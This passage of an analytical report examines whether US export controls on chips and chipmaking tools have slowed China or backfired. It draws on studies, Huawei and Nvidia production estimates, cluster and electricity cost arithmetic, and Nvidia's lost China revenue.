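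Much also depends on foreign availability, meaning how easily buyers can get a controlled product from suppliers the controls don't reach. If a Chinese factory can replace an American machine with a Japanese one, the controls do little to hurt the factory or help Chinese toolmakers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, used monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of controlled products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries. It found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by about 21% but had no clear effect on US exports of chipmaking equipment. Equipment exports to China from the other main producers rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%.

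Some of that increase was probably stockpiling, since Chinese companies expected Japan and the Netherlands to introduce their own controls, as both did in 2023. The controls may therefore have led Chinese factories to expand sooner than planned, but with imported machines. That adds to China's output without making the country less dependent on foreign technology.

Companies also have more reason to research a replacement when an input becomes expensive or unavailable, an effect economists call induced innovation. Before the controls, a Chinese toolmaker with a slightly inferior etching machine had few buyers and little prospect of recovering the cost of improving it. Once its customers feared losing their American supplier, the same research became a better investment, though it could still fail and its engineers had to come from other projects.

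Extra customers also give a manufacturer more experience, which can lower its costs. In many industries the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time a manufacturer's cumulative output doubles, a pattern known as learning by doing. Suppose the cost per chip falls by 20% with each doubling, and the controls bring a Chinese factory enough extra orders for two more doublings. Its cost per chip falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of what it would have been without the controls. If limits on its tools then raise that reduced cost by 50%, it rises to 96% of what it would have been.

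That factory's cost ends up slightly lower than it would have been without the controls, but a small change in the assumptions would reverse the result. With only one extra doubling of cumulative output, its cost would be 20% higher. To break even, it needs about 1.8 extra doublings, or roughly three and a half times as much cumulative output. It also needs enough machines and memory to fill the orders. Without them, more demand raises the price of its chips but doesn't give it any more experience.

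### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade gives one country influence over another. A country can threaten to stop selling to a partner, and the threat works as long as the partner would find it hard to replace what it buys. Carrying out the threat gives the partner a strong reason to find other suppliers, so a government that uses this power may lose it.

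The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied a similar idea to modern networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that much of world trade and finance passes through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can cut off its rivals' access to it. They called this the chokepoint effect. The chip industry has several such hubs, including ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories, and the United States can reach both through its rules on foreign products made with American technology.

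In *A Model of the Chip War*, Park (2021) questioned the assumption that such networks stay fixed. His model has one advanced supplier, two customers and two weaker companies that could enter the market if they invested in better technology. Normally, the advanced supplier keeps them out by offering its customers a slightly better deal. When its government bans sales to one customer, it can no longer make that offer, so the customer helps pay for a weaker company to improve. By the time the ban ends, the customer and its new supplier have already paid for the better technology, and the old supplier faces a competitor that would not otherwise have entered. Park based the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking materials for South Korea, which he says helped new suppliers enter a market that Japan had monopolised.

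His result holds only if a potential competitor is close enough to make a usable substitute. China has several such companies in etching machines but none in the most advanced lithography. The new supplier in his model also has unrestricted access to whatever it needs, whereas the US restricts the inputs Chinese chipmakers can buy as well as the chips their customers can buy.

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, took account of another way controls can harm the country they target. In their model, a country's technology improves through its own research and through ideas that arrive with imports, for example when engineers study a foreign machine. From data on trade and patent citations between 1996 and 2019, they estimated that a 10% increase in trade raises the flow of knowledge by about 3% to 5%. At that rate, halving a sector's reliance on imports from the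 United States would reduce the knowledge it gets from those imports by 19% to 29%.

Ma and his co-authors then simulated the effect of US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the simulation, Chinese research spending in the affected sectors rose, but not by enough to make up for the lost knowledge, so China's technology in those sectors declined. American companies lost customers and also did less research. Real income fell by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. In a later version of the work, they again found slower technological progress in both countries.

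This simulation covers many goods besides chips and starts from the economy of 2015 to 2019. The loss of knowledge may also be concentrated in a few areas. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied patent applications between the two countries from 2015 to 2020 and found that tensions reduced them in only a limited number of fields. These tended to be fields that relied heavily on basic science or in which China was close behind the United States.

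### Studies that compare affected companies with similar ones

The best evidence that export controls can stimulate Chinese innovation comes from an older rule. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain products with military uses, after dropping 18 of the 77 product categories it had listed. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the ones BIS dropped.

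Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so the companies found only some of what they needed elsewhere. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their patent applications in related technologies by 361%, but from a very low base. They went from about one application a year for every 50 suppliers to about one for every 11.

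BIS considered products' military value and whether other countries sold them when choosing which to drop, so the two groups of importers may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the increase in patents remained but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected companies' sales also fell by 3.4%.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) matched Chinese companies added to the US Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by citations from later patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Patenting also declined in fields that used the listed companies' technology,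 but it rose modestly in fields whose ideas those companies used.

In contrast, *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being put on the Entity List significantly increased companies' own research spending and patent applications. It studied companies traded on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. The different samples and periods may explain some of the disagreement. Companies with publicly traded shares can raise money for research more easily than most, and by 2022 they had had more time to respond.

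Patents are a better measure of effort than of success. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies shrank but mostly survived. Some may have moved business to new companies that weren't on the list, which the accounts would not show. Even so, losses this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that American restrictions usually make their targets stronger.

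None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2022 chip controls. But the World Bank study and the research on the 2007 rule both found gains among the companies or fields that supply the restricted ones. In the chip industry, those suppliers include makers of chipmaking equipment.

### Chinese toolmakers and their new customers

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. In *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that they had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls, despite years of state support. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. One toolmaker, Naura, reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC’s 28-nanometre production lines, which make an older generation of chips used in cars and appliances.

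CSIS argues that the controls solved a coordination problem for China. The Chinese government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips and machines, but they resisted because foreign products were better. Chinese toolmakers needed customers to test their machines so they could improve them, but customers wanted machines that already worked well. After 2022, any chipmaker could imagine suddenly losing its foreign suppliers, so companies that had resisted political pressure now had a commercial reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers as insurance.

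The same thing may be happening with software for AI chips. Nvidia improves its programming tools partly by working with developers who push its chips to their limits, and Huawei has lacked such customers. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Now that Chinese developers have more reason to use Ascend chips, they will find more faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this process has just begun and that Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

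Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) finds that chip controls do real harm in the short term, but that the main long-term effect of most such restrictions is to split markets and speed up the development of alternatives. This general conclusion is close to that of CSIS.

### What China had already planned

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them. In 2014 it set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, with about $20 billion. A second phase added about $28 billion from 2019. The Made in China 2025 programme set a target for Chinese chips to supply 70% of the domestic market by 2025. CSIS estimates total public funding at $150 billion. The Asia Society therefore argues that the controls "did not create the Chinese government's interest in indigenization". It also argues that they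 forced Chinese companies to use inferior products at a critical time.

New chip factories take years to build, so earlier decisions must have caused much of the growth just after 2022. Bonnet and colleagues found that China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023. They think the most likely cause was the opening of factories that the government had supported for years. In addition, most of the chips China makes are older types, which the controls on AI chips were never meant to stop.

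Falls in output should be read with the same caution. CSIS notes that China's production of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the main controls did not begin until October. To cause the whole decline, they would have had to cut fourth-quarter production by nearly 40%, which is not plausible.

The equipment figures are harder to explain by earlier plans alone. State funding increased from 2014, yet Chinese toolmakers had gained little market share by 2021. Their share rose sharply once customers faced the risk of a cutoff. Better machines and orders from new factories probably contributed, but the timing fits CSIS's explanation well. Still, Chinese chips met about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, less than half of China's overall target of 70%.

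### A larger share of a smaller market

CSIS also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. This figure alone doesn't show whether they are producing more, because their share also rises when foreign supply falls. For example, if Chinese customers buy foreign chips equivalent to 800,000 H100s a year and Chinese chips equivalent to 200,000, the Chinese share is 20%. If controls then cut the foreign supply to 200,000, the Chinese share rises to 50% without any increase in Chinese production, while the country's total supply falls from a million H100-equivalents to 400,000.

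The equipment market, by contrast, has been growing, so any company that gains share in it must also be selling more. CSIS found that many American toolmakers were still increasing their sales to China, though they sold less than they would have if Chinese customers weren't deliberately avoiding American products.

Output of Chinese AI chips has grown too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Other Chinese companies have begun to sell in quantity. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20, and at least nine companies, including Baidu and Cambricon, have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips each.

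But many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled these parts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on the memory available for each type of chip.

| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply | 750,000 |
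| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

By this estimate, about a third of the chips rely on foreign memory and only a sixth use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, so Huawei will have to increase its supply of Chinese HBM quickly just to maintain current production.

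Nvidia's output of computing power is growing faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 25 times Huawei's expected 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia would make four times as many chips, each with roughly seven times the computing power on paper. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed an even faster expansion at Huawei, to 4 million chips in 2027, five times as many as in 2025. It still expected Huawei to fall further behind because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

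### Yields, memory and lithography

SMIC's manufacturing is one reason Huawei's chips are weaker. SMIC doesn't have ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print fine circuit patterns on silicon, so it has to print a single fine layer in several passes. This takes longer and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips.

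Defects matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips are usable. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would be usable.

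This probably explains why Huawei made its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. With the defect density in the example, the usable share would rise from about 18% to 35%, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. But each chip would have much less silicon.

The Asia Society reports, without giving a source, that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that its yield (the share of dies that work) is about a third of TSMC's. If the extra cost applies to each wafer, a working chip from SMIC costs more than four times as much as one from TSMC. At the 20% learning rate used earlier, SMIC would need more than six extra doublings of output to make up the difference. The controls caused only part of this gap, because SMIC was well behind TSMC before they began.

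The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output even more than SMIC's yields do. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, only recently began making HBM in quantity. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If that happens, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would grow roughly eightfold in two years, to about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. That would be remarkable progress for an industry that made almost no HBM when Washington restricted imports, but the output would still be about 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year.

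Progress in lithography is less certain. According to CSIS, scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine. Former ASML engineers on the team used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype is far from a machine that can run all day in a factory, and China would have to make the parts itself to produce many such machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines to be in use until after 2030.

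Huawei plans to increase transistor density by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. Most of the machines needed to bond two layers together are free of export controls, which is probably partly why Huawei chose this method. This looks like a clear case of induced innovation, in which the controls pushed research towards methods they didn't restrict. But the first AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

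In September 2026 Huawei announced an accelerated schedule for its next chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took this into account and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total computing power produced until 2030. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's HBM production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make chips equivalent to between 12 and 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. But it is about three to four times the computing power of all the AI chips inside China in mid-2026, so China could fail to catch up with Nvidia and still have enough chips for military or other high-priority work.

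### What Huawei would have had without the controls

Without any American restrictions, Huawei could have kept making its AI chips at TSMC, as it did with the first Ascend 910, and bought HBM from South Korea. Its chips would have been better and it could have made more of them, but it would have had to compete with Nvidia for customers. SMIC would have received fewer orders for advanced chips, but it could have bought better machines. Chinese toolmakers are the most likely to have been worse off, because their customers would have had less reason to leave foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that the equipment controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale advanced AI requires.

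The claim that the controls backfired is therefore strongest for the ban on selling finished American chips, since that ban gives Huawei customers without taking away any of its inputs. Even this effect is probably limited for now, because Huawei already can't make enough chips for its customers and can't make many more until it has more memory. Extra demand mostly brings more programmers to its software and lets it charge higher prices, which gives it money for research.

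That could change. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, after which Huawei will be limited more by how weak its chips are than by how many it can make. Customers who could buy from either company would then have more reason to choose Nvidia, so a ban on selling them Nvidia's chips would help Huawei more than it does today.

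## Whether large clusters and cheap electricity make up for weaker chips

Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and China has the electricity to run them. But this takes more chips for the same computing power, and Huawei already makes too few. The blogger leonliao is more optimistic, arguing in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that China may not have to match Nvidia's chips if it builds good enough systems from its own. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that Elon Musk has predicted China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it is adding electricity so much faster than the United States.

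### How chips share the work

Developers can split a training run in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups combine their results after every step. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next group. Tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided when it trained V3, divides individual matrix multiplications among chips, and expert parallelism spreads a model's experts across them. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them Huawei engineers, note in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that data and pipeline parallelism need only modest traffic between servers. Tensor and expert parallelism need constant exchanges with very little delay, so developers often confine them to one server, where the links are fastest.

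Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic but not necessarily the exchange of results between chips. Suppose 1,000 chips take 100 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one training step and another 10 to exchange results, so they spend 91% of their time computing. With 10,000 chips the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds, but if the exchange still takes 10, the chips compute only half the time. Ten times as many chips then make the cluster only 5.5 times as fast. Good software can do some of the exchange during the arithmetic, as DeepSeek's did. But a developer with weaker chips needs more of them for the same job, so it runs into this problem sooner and depends more on fast links.

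Large clusters also break down more often. Copper cables work only over short distances, so Huawei uses optical modules to connect chips in different racks. Its CloudMatrix 384 system has 6,912 of these modules (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). If each module failed once a century on average, one would fail about every five days. In a system of 8,192 chips with the same number of modules per chip, one would fail about every six hours. A network can often send data around a broken link, but a failed chip may force the developer to restart training from the last saved copy. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power.

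Inference is easier to divide, because different users' requests don't depend on each other. In its first stage, prefill, the model reads the user's text, which requires mostly arithmetic. In the second, decode, it writes the answer token by token, which requires fast memory. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei designed the slower-memory version of its Ascend 950 for prefill.

Zuo and colleagues tested Huawei's CloudMatrix on DeepSeek-R1. For decode, they spread the model over 160 chips, so that each of the 320 dies held a single expert and had fewer parameters to fetch from memory. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second, with every user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s averaged 1,850 per chip in everyday service. With a 15-millisecond limit, CloudMatrix's output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. These are good results for Huawei, although Nvidia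 has since released chips much faster than the H800.

The evidence on training is more mixed. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips, but the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim. If it is true, Chinese companies can already run clusters of that size well enough to finish training a large model.

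### Huawei's systems and Nvidia's rack

Huawei introduced CloudMatrix in 2025 and planned to ship the much larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD in the last quarter of 2026. The table compares them with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Its totals are each chip's specifications multiplied by the number of chips, using figures from Epoch AI and TechPowerUp.

| | Nvidia NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
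|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 180 | 290 | 4,100 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 14 | 49 | 1,180 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 580 | 1,230 | 32,800 |
| Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | roughly 15,000 |

CloudMatrix has about 1.6 times the computing power of Nvidia's rack and 3.6 times the memory, but it needs more than five times as many chips and 16 racks instead of one. Shilov calculates in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* that Nvidia's system does 2.3 times as much work per unit of energy. Patel and colleagues put the figure at 2.5. Two of Nvidia's racks would have more computing power than one CloudMatrix and use about half the electricity, though data would move between the racks at a ninth of the speed it moves inside them.

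CloudMatrix's lead in computing power also depends on the type of arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, CloudMatrix reaches 300 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) and Nvidia's rack reaches 180, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. With 4-bit numbers, which can speed up inference, Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,440 petaflops for its rack. The Ascend 910C chips in CloudMatrix were designed for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but the newer Ascend 950 can also do 4-bit arithmetic.

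The SuperPoD has as much computing power as about 23 of Nvidia's racks, but it would draw roughly 15 megawatts, compared with 3.3 megawatts for the racks. The 15-megawatt figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate for a future data centre with Ascend 950 chips, which works out at 1.8 kilowatts per chip. It may be too high, because it implies that the 950 uses nearly twice as much energy per operation as the older 910C.

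The link speeds in the table are not fully comparable either. In Nvidia's rack and in CloudMatrix, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them do so at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips. Instead, Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. The SuperPoD's 1.0 terabyte a second is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and data going to a distant pod may be delayed by congestion. Performance will therefore depend on how well Huawei's software keeps the heaviest data exchanges among neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge this.

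Other Chinese chipmakers are taking the same approach. Cao (2026), in *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks*, reported that companies including Huawei and Biren showed such systems at a Shanghai conference in July, and that Morgan Stanley saw competition in China moving from single chips to connections, shared memory and reliability. This is a sensible response to the controls, since China is good at making networking equipment. It gets more out of each chip in a cluster but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

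### What cheap electricity is worth

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Suppose a chip costs $35,000, including its share of the server and building, and runs for four years, or about 35,000 hours. That is $1.00 an hour. If it draws 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 11 cents an hour. Halving the price of electricity would save less than 6 cents of the $1.11 total, or 5%. The power draw could be somewhat higher, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, which implies about 1.75 kilowatts for each H100. Halving the price would then save 6%.

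A chip that costs the same for the same computing power but uses two to three times as much energy per operation would need 22 to 34 cents of electricity an hour, raising the total cost to between $1.22 and $1.34. Halving the electricity price would save its owner 9% to 13%, a larger share than for the more efficient chip. The total would then be between $1.11 and $1.17, so half-price electricity just offsets a twofold disadvantage in efficiency but doesn't quite offset a threefold one.

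The price of the chips matters far more than the price of electricity. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best Ascend 950, assuming that the B300 costs $40,000 and the Ascend $20,000. Even free electricity could not make up for that difference. However, the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar, so Huawei may be able to compete on cost when a model is writing long answers.

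### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei has built a campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where power and land are plentiful. In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the campus's computing power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building, which indicate how much heat the computers inside can give off and therefore how much electricity they can use. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

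Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the range is about 12%. They found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size two years later, while the record doubled every seven months.

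Electricity can't explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computers' power at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, matching Colossus 2 would take about 2.4 gigawatts. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.4 gigawatts every three days. Much of this will be wind and solar, which run at full power only part of the time, but two weeks' additions would be enough even if only a fifth of the new capacity were steadily available. Finding 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs would be harder, since Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

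Huawei could have built a bigger site by putting more of its chips in one place. By August, Horinger had used only 11% of the 907,000 910C chips sold. All of those chips together would have about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The 7% figure would therefore exaggerate China's disadvantage if Beijing were willing to take chips from all other users for one enormous project.

Construction doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023 and had the first AI building running by June 2025. Another building was almost complete in February 2025 but wasn't running until May 2026. Some of its cooling towers were missing for part of that time, but a wait for chips could also have caused the delay. About a quarter of the rack space in the wider Horinger district is reportedly empty.

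Horinger can also be used to check the electricity calculation. Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $1.6 billion a year over four years. Excluding cooling, running 170 megawatts of computers all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $120 million, or 7% of the combined annual cost. Epoch AI's cost estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so they probably reflect a general rule of thumb and not what Huawei paid.

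### Where power is the limit

Electricity supply is a much bigger problem for data centres in the United States than in China. Yew and Wen report that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. Chinese data centres used about 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 for American ones, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. Data centres therefore use roughly 4–5% of the electricity in the United States, but little more than 1% in China. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs and wrote that people there considered energy a "solved problem", according to Fortune.

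American developers can also wait years for a connection to the grid. The International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years, and that waiting times for critical grid parts have doubled in three years. Everlyn and colleagues found that companies in China routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the 2026 elections to push American developers to less suitable places where they will wait longer for electricity.

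Waiting for power costs far more than paying a high price for it. If the $35,000 chip sits idle for one of its four years, the owner loses $8,750 of its value. Four years of electricity for the same chip costs about $3,900. A developer that can get gas turbines would therefore rather generate its own electricity at double the price than wait a year for the grid. This helps explain why American companies have kept building so quickly. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck for them than most people thought.

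An American company that can't get more electricity could also increase its computing power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Efficiency gains are therefore most valuable in the United States, which already has the more efficient chips.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes energy supply and transmission as the main constraints on AI data centres outside China, while chip restrictions cap computing power inside it. That probably won't change before 2030. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei might make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would need 25 to 38 gigawatts at Horinger's rate of power use. That is more than all of China's data centres have today, but at most about an eighth of the generating capacity China plans to add in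 an average year. Some local grids might fall short, but the country as a whole would have enough power.

Chip imports could make China run short of power sooner, but only if they were very large. The Council on Foreign Relations found that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need only about 4 gigawatts, so China could put them to work quickly. Its electricity therefore makes each chip that gets through the controls more useful, and large exports of American chips would help China more than they would help a country with little spare power.

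## Lost US sales and the argument for keeping China dependent

Nvidia is the most vocal proponent of the claim that lost sales weaken American innovation, but its own record gives the claim little support. It has lost a lot of business in China, yet it spends more on research than ever. Beijing has limited the plan to keep China dependent on American chips. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, Beijing let in only a small part of what Chinese companies wanted to buy.

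### What Nvidia lost in China

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January. The table takes revenue from Nvidia's *Segment Information* and research spending from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. "China" means customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong.

| Year ending | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
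| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% | 14.2% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% | 9.9% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% | 8.6% |

Sales to China doubled in the second of these years, well after the controls began, because Nvidia could still sell chips such as the H20 that met the limits. They then fell by 21% while total revenue rose by 65%. From February to April 2026, Nvidia earned $4.6 billion from Chinese customers, or 6% of its revenue, down from $9.7 billion, or 22%, a year earlier.

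If China had kept its 19% share of Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2026 and sales elsewhere had stayed the same, Nvidia would have sold about $47 billion to Chinese customers, $27 billion more than it did. This is a rough estimate of the loss. It could be too high because it assumes that Chinese companies would have raised their spending as fast as American ones, which is doubtful, and that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. It could also be too low because the controls were already holding down China's share when it was 19%.

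Nvidia also records some Chinese demand under other countries. It sells many chips to Taiwanese companies that build servers and sell them on. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end users in the United States and Europe, which leaves up to $10 billion for everywhere else, including Southeast Asian data centres with Chinese tenants. Sales to those data centres were legal until November 2026, so the controls at first moved some of Nvidia's Chinese business abroad and only later put that business at risk.

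The US government clearly caused the first big loss. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 in China would require a licence. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. ITIF's figure of $5.5 billion for the charge was about $1 billion too high. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, also wrote off stock of the weaker AI chip it had designed for China.

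Beijing was responsible for much of Nvidia's loss of H20 sales after the US government granted export licences for the chip in August 2025. Chinese officials had told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and the licences brought Nvidia only about $60 million, roughly 1% of what it had earned from the H20 in a single quarter. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that November that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

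Beijing caused only part of the losses after August 2025. Washington still barred Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were far better than the H20, and Chinese companies would surely have bought some of them. Beijing's distrust of American suppliers also stems partly from the earlier controls.

Estimates of Nvidia's market share in China vary widely. Jensen Huang told investors that it had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Timing may explain part of the gap, since a figure for the whole of 2025 includes several months of normal H20 sales. Huang also had a reason to describe the loss as total, because he wanted the controls loosened.

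American makers of chipmaking equipment have lost market share to Chinese toolmakers, but the market was growing, so many of them were still increasing their sales in China at the time of CSIS's analysis.

### Whether the losses weakened American research

Nvidia's accounts allow a simple check of ITIF's claim that chip companies shut out of China will do less research. Nvidia's research spending, calculated by multiplying the last column of the table by total revenue, rose from under $9 billion to more than $18 billion in two years. It rose by more than 40% in the second year, when sales to China fell.

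Since then the company has grown even faster. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57% to $9.2 billion. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, which is more than its revenue from China in any full year. With that much cash to spare, Nvidia is not cutting research for lack of Chinese sales.

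Nvidia might have spent a little more on research if its Chinese business had been larger, and it may have missed useful knowledge from working with Chinese engineers. Neither effect would show up in this comparison. But if ITIF's mechanism were strong, research spending should at least have slowed when Chinese revenue fell, and instead it grew faster.

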